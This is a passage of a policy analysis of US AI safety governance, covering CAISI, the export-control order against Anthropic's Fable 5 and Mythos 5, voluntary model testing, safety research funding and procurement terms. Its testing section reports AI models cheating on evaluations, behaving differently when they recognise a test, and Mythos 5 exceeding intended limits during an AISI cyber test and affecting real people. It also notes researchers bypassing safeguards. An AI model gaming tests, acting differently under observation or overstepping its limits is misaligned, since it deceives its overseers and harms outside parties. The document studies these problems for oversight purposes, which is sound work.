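More recently, officials asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyber and biological threats. Others think a center closer to the president could become more prominent and get more money.

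Companies and other agencies can easily ignore a small office inside NIST, and the president's attention could change that quickly. But evaluators who owe their influence to the White House may find it harder to report that a favored company's model is dangerous. The former officials did not say that anyone had changed a finding, but the halt in publishing would make such a change hard for outsiders to detect.

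### The bill to put CAISI into law

Secretaries of commerce created and remade the center without a dedicated statute, and a later secretary could remake it again. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

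Obernolte said that amount was too small for the center's responsibilities. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, slightly more than the British institute seems to receive, and another to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher budget but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

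A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) leaves the question of stronger powers for later. It provides for a possible study by the secretary of commerce on making the center an agency of the department, with recommendations to Congress on the center's funding and any additional authority it should have.

Authorizing $20 million would not provide the money, which Congress must appropriate in a separate act. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in regular discretionary funding for all the agencies it covers. Its opening summary supports AI research at NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. An analyst estimating what the center can do in 2027 should start from $10 million and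 treat $20 million or $100 million as possible expansions.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public in the second week of June 2026. Mythos 5 itself went only to a limited group of users. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, whether in the United States or abroad.

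The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the directive under its export control powers. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

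Export controls mostly restrict what companies send abroad, but they also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national inside the United States gains access to controlled technology. BIS can notify an individual company that it needs a license where the risk of diversion to certain end uses is unacceptable. VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* explains that such a notice is often called an "is informed" letter; the directive to Anthropic seems to have been one. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

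The Atlantic Council considered export controls a poor legal fit. They normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but BIS named no prohibited use and restricted the whole service for an entire class of people.

The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made an argument similar to Anthropic's in an open letter. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

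Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick said the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order.

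Taking part in voluntary testing also did not protect Anthropic from a federal order in this episode. Government experts had spent weeks examining Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company. Another part of the same department could still issue the order because CAISI's tests do not end in an approval that binds the rest of the government.

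### Can a developer really say no?

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" but saw cooperation as the best route to a wider release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved the wider release, and OpenAI launched the models broadly the next day. The request had delayed the broad launch by 13 days. Later that month, Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

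All of this happened before officials had finished the voluntary framework. Critics on the left and right concluded that the government was already licensing models in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary "in name only" and reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created involuntary licensing, with requirements that even the administration does not seem to know. Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite objection when Trump signed the order, saying that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans.

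OpenAI's choice is weaker evidence of compulsion than the order to Anthropic. OpenAI received a request, and it might have agreed without the earlier example, because it had worked with government testers since 2024. But by late June it knew that the government could restrict a leading model within hours, and there was no published standard for when this might happen.

The threat of a government restriction can bring in developers that would otherwise decline to take part in testing. Suppose that taking part costs a developer *D*, mostly through delay, and that a restriction would cost it *L*. If taking part lowers the probability of a restriction by *d*, the developer gains when *dL* is greater than *D*. If *D* is $60 million and *L* is $1 billion, the developer should take part if doing so lowers the probability by more than 6 percentage points.

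It can also make them less candid. If a developer expects CAISI to pass a worrying result to BIS, handing over a model might raise the probability of a restriction. *d* would then be negative, and the developer would do better to stay out or share as little as possible. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, and recommends that review thresholds not depend on what companies volunteer.

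Its proposed remedy would give CAISI the leading role in evaluation and let BIS restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. The government would publish its criteria, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence. Developers would better understand the risks of taking part, but CAISI would no longer be only a voluntary tester, because its findings could lead to a binding restriction.

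CAISI's programme and the EO 14409 framework remain non-regulatory because a developer can still legally decline to join. The order to Anthropic was legally binding, but it did not need the analysis that a binding rule normally does, because Executive Order 12866 covers agency statements of general applicability and the order was a letter to one company. Commerce could therefore take a widely used model offline without first comparing the costs with those of a narrower restriction or a quick repair. If the threat of another such letter keeps developers in the voluntary schemes, an analyst should count the expected cost of these interventions as part of the schemes' cost.

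## Does voluntary testing reduce risk or only measure it?

A test by itself does not make a model safer. Voluntary testing reduces risk only if the tester gets access, the test detects a dangerous ability or a flaw in the safeguards, the developer fixes the problem, and the fix still works once people are using the model.

Testing can also help people outside the company. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute said it works with developers both to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. A government that learns a model is unusually good at hacking can warn banks and power companies even if the developer changes nothing.

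### Access

An agreement to cooperate does not guarantee that a developer will submit every model for testing. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Only a set of US organizations could use the model, and Anthropic was working with the US government to widen access. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

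Testers also need access to more than the public product. In 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor its systems, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic gave American and British testers similar help, including details of its safeguard design.

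Private testers often get much less access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers often share a single connection to a model, with limits on its use. Some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, blamed the voluntary arrangement, under which testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. CAISI and AISI may be in a stronger position than a small private group, but AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied whether models cheat.

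Access just before release may also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, points out that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened during an internal test. Hobbhahn and some other evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

### Detection

AI agents can score well on a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman describe two ways this happens. A model may get hold of the solution, for example by finding it online, or exploit a weakness in the automatic scoring. They searched CAISI's past test logs and found successful cheating in at least 0.1 to 4.8 percent of them, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. The highest rate was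 on an internal test of cyber skills.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, counting both failed and successful attempts. More capable models did not do so consistently more often. Asking the models about it did not solve the problem, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff read test transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they believe no undetected cheating has inflated those results. AISI warns that faster releases could leave too little time for this review.

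Cheating on a test usually makes a model look more capable than it is. If the test is for dangerous abilities, officials could worry about a harmless model, or its developer could delay its release. The error is more serious when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use, because the tester may then miss a real danger.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test. That figure does not show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior. In its own behavioral audits, Anthropic came closer to measuring this by examining signals inside the model. In 43 percent of transcripts, the signals linked a belief that the situation was a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.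 But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit's results for the belief's effect.

This problem probably affects tests for loss of control most, because they depend on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. It should matter less when evaluators test a separate filter that blocks forbidden answers. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, where evaluators largely need to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards stop it, but a model that picked up signs of a test could still perform below its ability.

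Harder tests are also expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a version of a popular cyber benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI uses, contains 41 known flaws. Buying 41 unpublished ones at those prices would cost about $2 million to $4 million, or 20 to 40 percent of CAISI's annual budget.

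Testing can cause harm too. In 9 of 43 runs of an AISI cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. An analyst should count the expected damage from such accidents as a cost of testing, along with salaries and computing power.

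### Correction

The best-documented repairs come from 2025. That July, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning of them.

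CAISI's team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team found that this was wrong and built a demonstration that worked about half the time. Testers with only a day or two might have stopped at the first conclusion.

AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would test a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would test it again. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Anyone trying to develop a way around the full system would probably have set off enough warnings for OpenAI to ban them.

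Anthropic had a similar experience with the filters it uses to catch attempts to misuse its models. CAISI and AISI found weaknesses in the filters both before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, and one finding led it to redesign its safeguards to address a whole class of weakness instead of a single example. It did not say how long the repairs took.

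These cases show that developers sometimes fix what a government tester finds, even though no law requires it. They do not show what share of the problems found by testing are then fixed. OpenAI wrote that "some" of AISI's reports led to each type of repair, without saying how many led to none. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which cases to describe, though NIST also credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies.

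The repairs also served the companies' interests. A flaw that lets attackers impersonate customers is bad for business, and OpenAI could fix it in a day. Neither company reported delaying or withholding a model because of the testers' findings. A developer might respond differently if a finding called for three more months of work while a competitor was about to release a model.

Export restrictions like those on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give a developer a much stronger reason to act quickly than a CAISI finding does, but they cut off the model's users in the meantime.

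### Whether the correction holds

AISI took six hours to develop a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI responded by updating the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. The public therefore could not know whether the updates were enough.

A clean test result can also be short-lived. In weeks of testing, evaluators found no universal way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Amazon researchers reportedly found a narrower way within days of its launch. Results depend heavily on which weaknesses evaluators look for and how long they have.

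Repairs to software should last longer than filters that block harmful requests. Once OpenAI has closed a particular hole in its software, an attacker needs to find a different one. A filter has to recognize harmful requests in forms its designers may never have seen, so attackers can keep trying new forms. The filter also protects only the copies of a model that run behind it, and the next model will need its own tests.

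### Testing Chinese models without permission

CAISI did not need consent from Z.ai, a Beijing-based company, to test GLM-5.2 because the model's weights were public. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai had no control over CAISI's access or the length of the test. CAISI completed its assessment on July 8, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026).

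CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable one with public weights at its release. Its overall abilities matched those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, compared with 44 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, and 80 percent for Mythos Preview.

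GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing software attacks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. But it seemed harder for attackers to hijack than other Chinese models with public weights.

A company choosing a model could use these results. Z.ai had published no results on cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. It had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

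The assessment could do much less to reduce misuse. Z.ai had no duty to respond to it, and CAISI pointed out that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Better safeguards in the next version would not change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

### What crash-test ratings changed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published crash-test results for new cars since the 1979 model year. It buys the cars and crashes them without needing the manufacturer's consent, much as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Cars must also meet binding safety standards, but a manufacturer can legally keep selling a car that meets them even if it gets a poor rating.

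The ratings reflect real differences in drivers' risk of death. In a 1994 report, Charles Kahane of NHTSA studied 396 head-on collisions between cars from model years 1979 to 1991 in which both drivers wore seat belts. When a car with a good score collided with a car of equal weight and a poor score, the driver of the better-scoring car had a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death. Scores improved steadily over those model years, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by a similar 20 to 25 percent.

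Manufacturers might have made some of those improvements anyway, so the fall does not show how much the ratings contributed. The GAO concluded in 2005 that the ratings had encouraged manufacturers to build safer vehicles. But by then most vehicles scored so well that buyers could see little difference between them, and manufacturers had little reason to improve further.

A later test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private group funded by insurers, gives clearer evidence that manufacturers respond to ratings. In 2012 the group began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit a barrier. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers redesigned them. In 2016 the group ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on that side, because manufacturers had often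 improved little beyond what the original test measured.

AI developers have a similar reason to focus on whatever testers publish. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Testers can keep some questions private and replace them regularly, as long as they publish enough for outsiders to understand the scores.

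As long as CAISI's test results stay secret, AI developers avoid much of the pressure that seems to have worked on car manufacturers, and outsiders cannot tell whether developers fix the problems testers find.

Testers can publish results without helping attackers. OpenAI, for example, described the flaws in ChatGPT Agent after fixing them. AISI has also published unflattering findings about models from companies that give it access, including that all of the models tried to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to provide models since AISI began publishing such results. Publishing is still a risk for the institute, because a company that dislikes one result can withhold its next model.

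### Which limits a mandate would share

A binding rule could help most with access and correction. It could require developers to submit every frontier model, give testers several weeks and provide a version without safeguards. It could also prohibit release until the developer had fixed serious problems and the tester had checked the final version. In the GPT-5.5 case, such a rule would have let AISI insist on a working configuration before finishing its evaluation.

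Making tests mandatory would not stop models from cheating on them or detecting that they were being tested. Volkswagen cheated on mandatory emissions tests in a similar way, by selling diesel cars with software that recognized the tests and reduced pollution during them. Unpublished software flaws would cost just as much under a mandate, although Congress could charge developers for them. More testing could also cause more accidents.

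A mandate, like the threat of export restrictions, might also make developers less candid. OpenAI and Anthropic offered internal documents and regular meetings in 2025. A company facing a penalty might instead provide only what the rule listed, so the agency would need enough expertise to know what to ask for.

The case for binding rules is therefore strongest where developers withhold models from testers or leave known problems unfixed. If the main weakness of testing is that it misses dangers, the power to block a release adds little, and an official pass could make customers less careful.

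## What would public money for safety research buy?

A test can reveal a problem that nobody yet knows how to fix. For example, researchers cannot reliably tell whether a capable model behaves well only because its input looks like a test. The government could pay people to look for better methods without requiring anything of developers.

The knowledge that safety research produces is a public good. Any number of companies can use the same safety method, and once it is published, its discoverer cannot easily stop them. Companies tend to spend too little on such goods. Suppose a way to detect deceptive models would cost $100 million to develop and would prevent $1 billion of expected losses. Five developers would each save $30 million in lawsuits and lost business. None of them would pay for it alone, and although together they would save $150 million, each would rather wait for a rival to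 pay.

If each of the five companies stood to save only $15 million, even a jointly funded project would lose them money, because nearly all the benefit would go to people outside the industry.

Competition makes this worse. Stanford economist Charles Jones told Gilson (2026) that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps racing because slowing down alone would change little. A lab that moved staff and chips from new capabilities to safety would face the same problem.

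### What companies already spend

Developers still pay for a good deal of safety research, partly because customers want models that follow instructions and resist attacks. How much they spend is hard to establish. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research, 50 percent into making models more capable and 45 percent into serving customers. The 5 percent is an assumption, and real shares may differ.

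Some pledges and proposals have gone much further. As Gan recounts, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### What the federal government funds

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. That covers all AI work, including its use in other sciences and worker training. Grants specifically for safety have been far smaller. In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, a private donor.

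Congress directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST for fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million for CAISI, Federal Budget IQ reported. The administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to budget slides from NIST (2026). The slides describe the purpose as speeding up innovation and helping American AI dominate foreign competitors, so safety research might get only part of the increase.

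DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funds AI security project by project. Its best-known recent effort, the AI Cyber Challenge, offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years.

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary access framework, also told the White House budget office to look for existing grant money that could go to AI tools for finding software flaws. The published instruction doesn't specify an amount. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated, so any grant under it would take money from some other project. The Service also sees a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

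Most other research budgets are under pressure. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion in the title would come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, and is meant for using AI in science rather than making AI safe.

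A House bill would cut NSF by 20 percent, to $7 billion, according to *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats say it would also give NIST's research programmes $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026. CAISI, which is part of NIST, could therefore grow even as NIST's research funding falls.

Money that Congress appropriates may not reach researchers. Congress mostly rejected the administration's earlier cuts to science, but the administration appears to be withholding funds at several agencies, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026). Lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. A proposed rule would also let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Zoe Lofgren, who is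 likely to lead the House Science Committee from January, wants to write stricter spending instructions into law. An analyst should allow for the chance that a three-year safety project loses its funding in the second year.

### What Britain funds

Britain's Alignment Project, run by its AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It has over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $35 million, or three times NSF's 2023 awards for safety research. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of it, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

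In October 2026, the British government announced much larger sums. The institute will get an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Another £165 million will go to protection against biological threats, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models.

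The £120 million alone is more than five times the $28 million the US administration requested for CAISI, though HM Treasury did not say how many years it covers. Grants for outside researchers are less secure. The UK government said in February that the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer, but AISI tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

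### Four ways to spend the money

Grants suit open questions because the funder does not need to know in advance what a solution looks like. The Alignment Project first asked for short proposals, then gave each shortlisted team a sponsor from AISI, who spent four weeks helping to improve the full application (AISI, 2025). The public carries the risk of failure, since a team keeps its grant even if its idea doesn't work.

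A prize shifts more of that risk to the competitors, but the organizer must be able to measure success. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real programs so judges could count how many each system found. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

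The winning team, led by Georgia Tech, received $4 million of the $8.5 million shared by the top three. Competitors did not carry all the risk, because most of the remaining prize money had gone to teams earlier in the contest, some of it to help small companies take part. The finalists agreed to release their systems publicly, so a hospital or software maker can use them without buying anything from the winners.

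Such a contest would be harder to run for alignment. Organizers could train models with hidden bad behavior and ask teams to detect it, but a method that works on these models might fail on one that became deceptive on its own.

Shared computing helps researchers who have good ideas but cannot afford to run large models. NSF says it is supporting a pilot of a national AI research resource and setting up regional hubs to give scientists, students and teachers more computing power. Neither is reserved for safety research. Credits from AI companies, like those for the British lab, serve a similar purpose at less public cost, but researchers then depend on the companies whose models they study.

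The government can also hire its own researchers, as CAISI and its British counterpart do. These researchers can work with classified information and with models stripped of safeguards, which a company would hesitate to give to dozens of universities. They can change direction within days, without a new round of grant applications. But federal pay is low compared with what AI companies offer, and a small staff cannot try as many ideas as 60 outside teams.

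### How much would be worth spending?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) approaches the question much as an agency evaluates a safety rule. US agencies commonly value preventing one expected death at about $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of dying.

In his model, a typical person lives through one dangerous period of several years, spends *x* of an income *y* on reducing the risk, and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, AI causes human extinction with probability *δ*(*x*). Survivors enjoy a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximize

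*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*))*βV*

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption and *β* discounts the future. At the best choice, another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *η* is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent, and *v* is the value of remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With consumption of $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. If *η* is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, *s* is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

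The full model adds diminishing returns:

*δ*(*x*) = *δ*₀[(1 − *φ*) + *φe*^(−*αx*)]

The risk without spending is *δ*₀, and *φ* is the fraction of it that money can remove. Jones sets *α* using a more intuitive number, *ξ*, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a full year's GDP. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk and a ten-year period, sets both *φ* and *ξ* to one half, and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows his results for the baseline and for changes to one assumption at a time.

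| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
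| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

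But these shares look too high given the inputs used to calculate them. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would cut the baseline risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce risk by an amount worth about $33,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but his budget treats the ten-year period as one unit of income, so ten years of spending count as one. If both used the same units, each of the first dollars spent would return about 40 cents, and the baseline would justify no spending. The simulated shares would fall too.

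The case for spending is stronger if the risk is higher. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, each of the first dollars spent would return about $2. The Circular's discount rates of 3 and 7 percent would lower that return, since Jones uses a rate of only about 1 percent a year.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similarly large figure using a different approach in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even when its probability is about 1 percent. But that figure is for eliminating the risk entirely, which no research programme can guarantee.

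Nobody has measured the effect of the first few hundred million dollars, which matters most for a federal research budget. Under Jones's baseline curve, $100 million would lower the probability of extinction by about one in 90 million. The best research projects might do far better, since Jones uses the same curve for all spending. His "mitigation" also covers more than research. He compares it with what Americans gave up during Covid-19, about 4 percent of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 400 times what NSF spends on AI in total.

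### Would the research reduce risk?

Results may come too late. The Alignment Project opened for applications on July 30, 2025, and the government announced the first grants almost seven months later. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A three-year grant awarded at the start would still be running when the most dangerous period ended.

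That is a reason to start early, because safety knowledge lowers every later risk. In the same scenario, Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on assumed risks and describe research inside a lab with access to frontier models. University grants would probably take longer to reduce risk.

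Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn chatbots into commercial products. Attackers can also use tools built to help defenders find software flaws. In Gan's model, committing to a fixed share of safety research before knowing which methods work has little downside unless the research also advances capabilities. A funder can reduce the problem by favoring work with few commercial uses, such as protecting model weights from theft or checking whether a model hides its intentions.

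The same choice also reduces the risk that public money will replace private money, because developers have less to cut in areas they barely fund. If a $100 million programme led developers to cut their own safety budgets by $40 million, it would add only $60 million of research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project suggests that public programmes can also attract company money, although OpenAI may have taken the £5.6 million from other safety work.

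There may also be too few capable researchers. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to AISI. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, giving each an average of about £450,000. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million more. This suggests the field could absorb tens of millions more, but nothing close to 1 percent of GDP. Training more researchers would raise that limit over time, and NSF made its first awards under a scholarship programme for AI and cybersecurity in 2026.

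Developers do not have to adopt what the researchers find, but research can change their decision by making a precaution cheaper. Suppose a monitoring system costs a developer $50 million a year to run and saves it $10 million in damage and lost business. The developer will refuse it. If public research cuts the running cost to $5 million, the developer gains by adopting it. If a precaution slows a model down or delays its release, research may never make it profitable, in which case research funding alone will not get developers to use it.

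Other research does not depend on AI developers to be useful. Software makers can use the tools from DARPA's contest to repair their own programs. Health agencies can use better disease surveillance to detect an engineered pathogen, whichever AI model helped design it.

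## Can federal contracts and other benefits set safety terms?

When a precaution costs a developer more than it saves, the government can offer something in return for taking it. An agency might buy models only from companies that protect their model weights from theft. This is a procurement condition, a term that a company must accept to sell to the government. An agency might also lease land only to companies that let CAISI test the models they train there.

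### From policy to contract clause

A procurement condition often begins with an instruction from the president or OMB. Agencies turn it into purchasing policy, and contracting officers then write it into individual contracts as a clause. Standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers most agencies, or from an agency's own supplement to it.

The rules on "unbiased" AI went through each of these steps. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, OMB's director told agencies how to carry it out in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued an acquisition letter relaying the requirement to include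 the principles in all new solicitations and orders for large language models.

If a company breaks a clause, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or end the contract. Vought told agencies to label the relevant terms as material to eligibility and payment, which helps them terminate a contract for default if the company refuses to fix a violation. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly hides a material breach while taking payment. An agency can also suspend or debar a company, which generally shuts it out of new federal contracts.

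### The AI terms now in force

OMB issued two general memoranda on April 3, 2025. M-25-21, on agencies' use of AI, requires an agency to test a system and assess its likely impact before relying on it for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterward. M-25-22, on purchasing, deals mainly with data protection, performance and dependence on a single vendor. These rules could stop a faulty system from wrongly denying a person benefits, but they do not require anyone to check whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

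M-26-04 has even less to do with catastrophic risk. Its two principles are that language models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document. Model cards often list known risks and test results, so a buyer may learn something about dangerous capabilities. But the memorandum directs agencies to limit any further questions to matters directly relevant to the two principles. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

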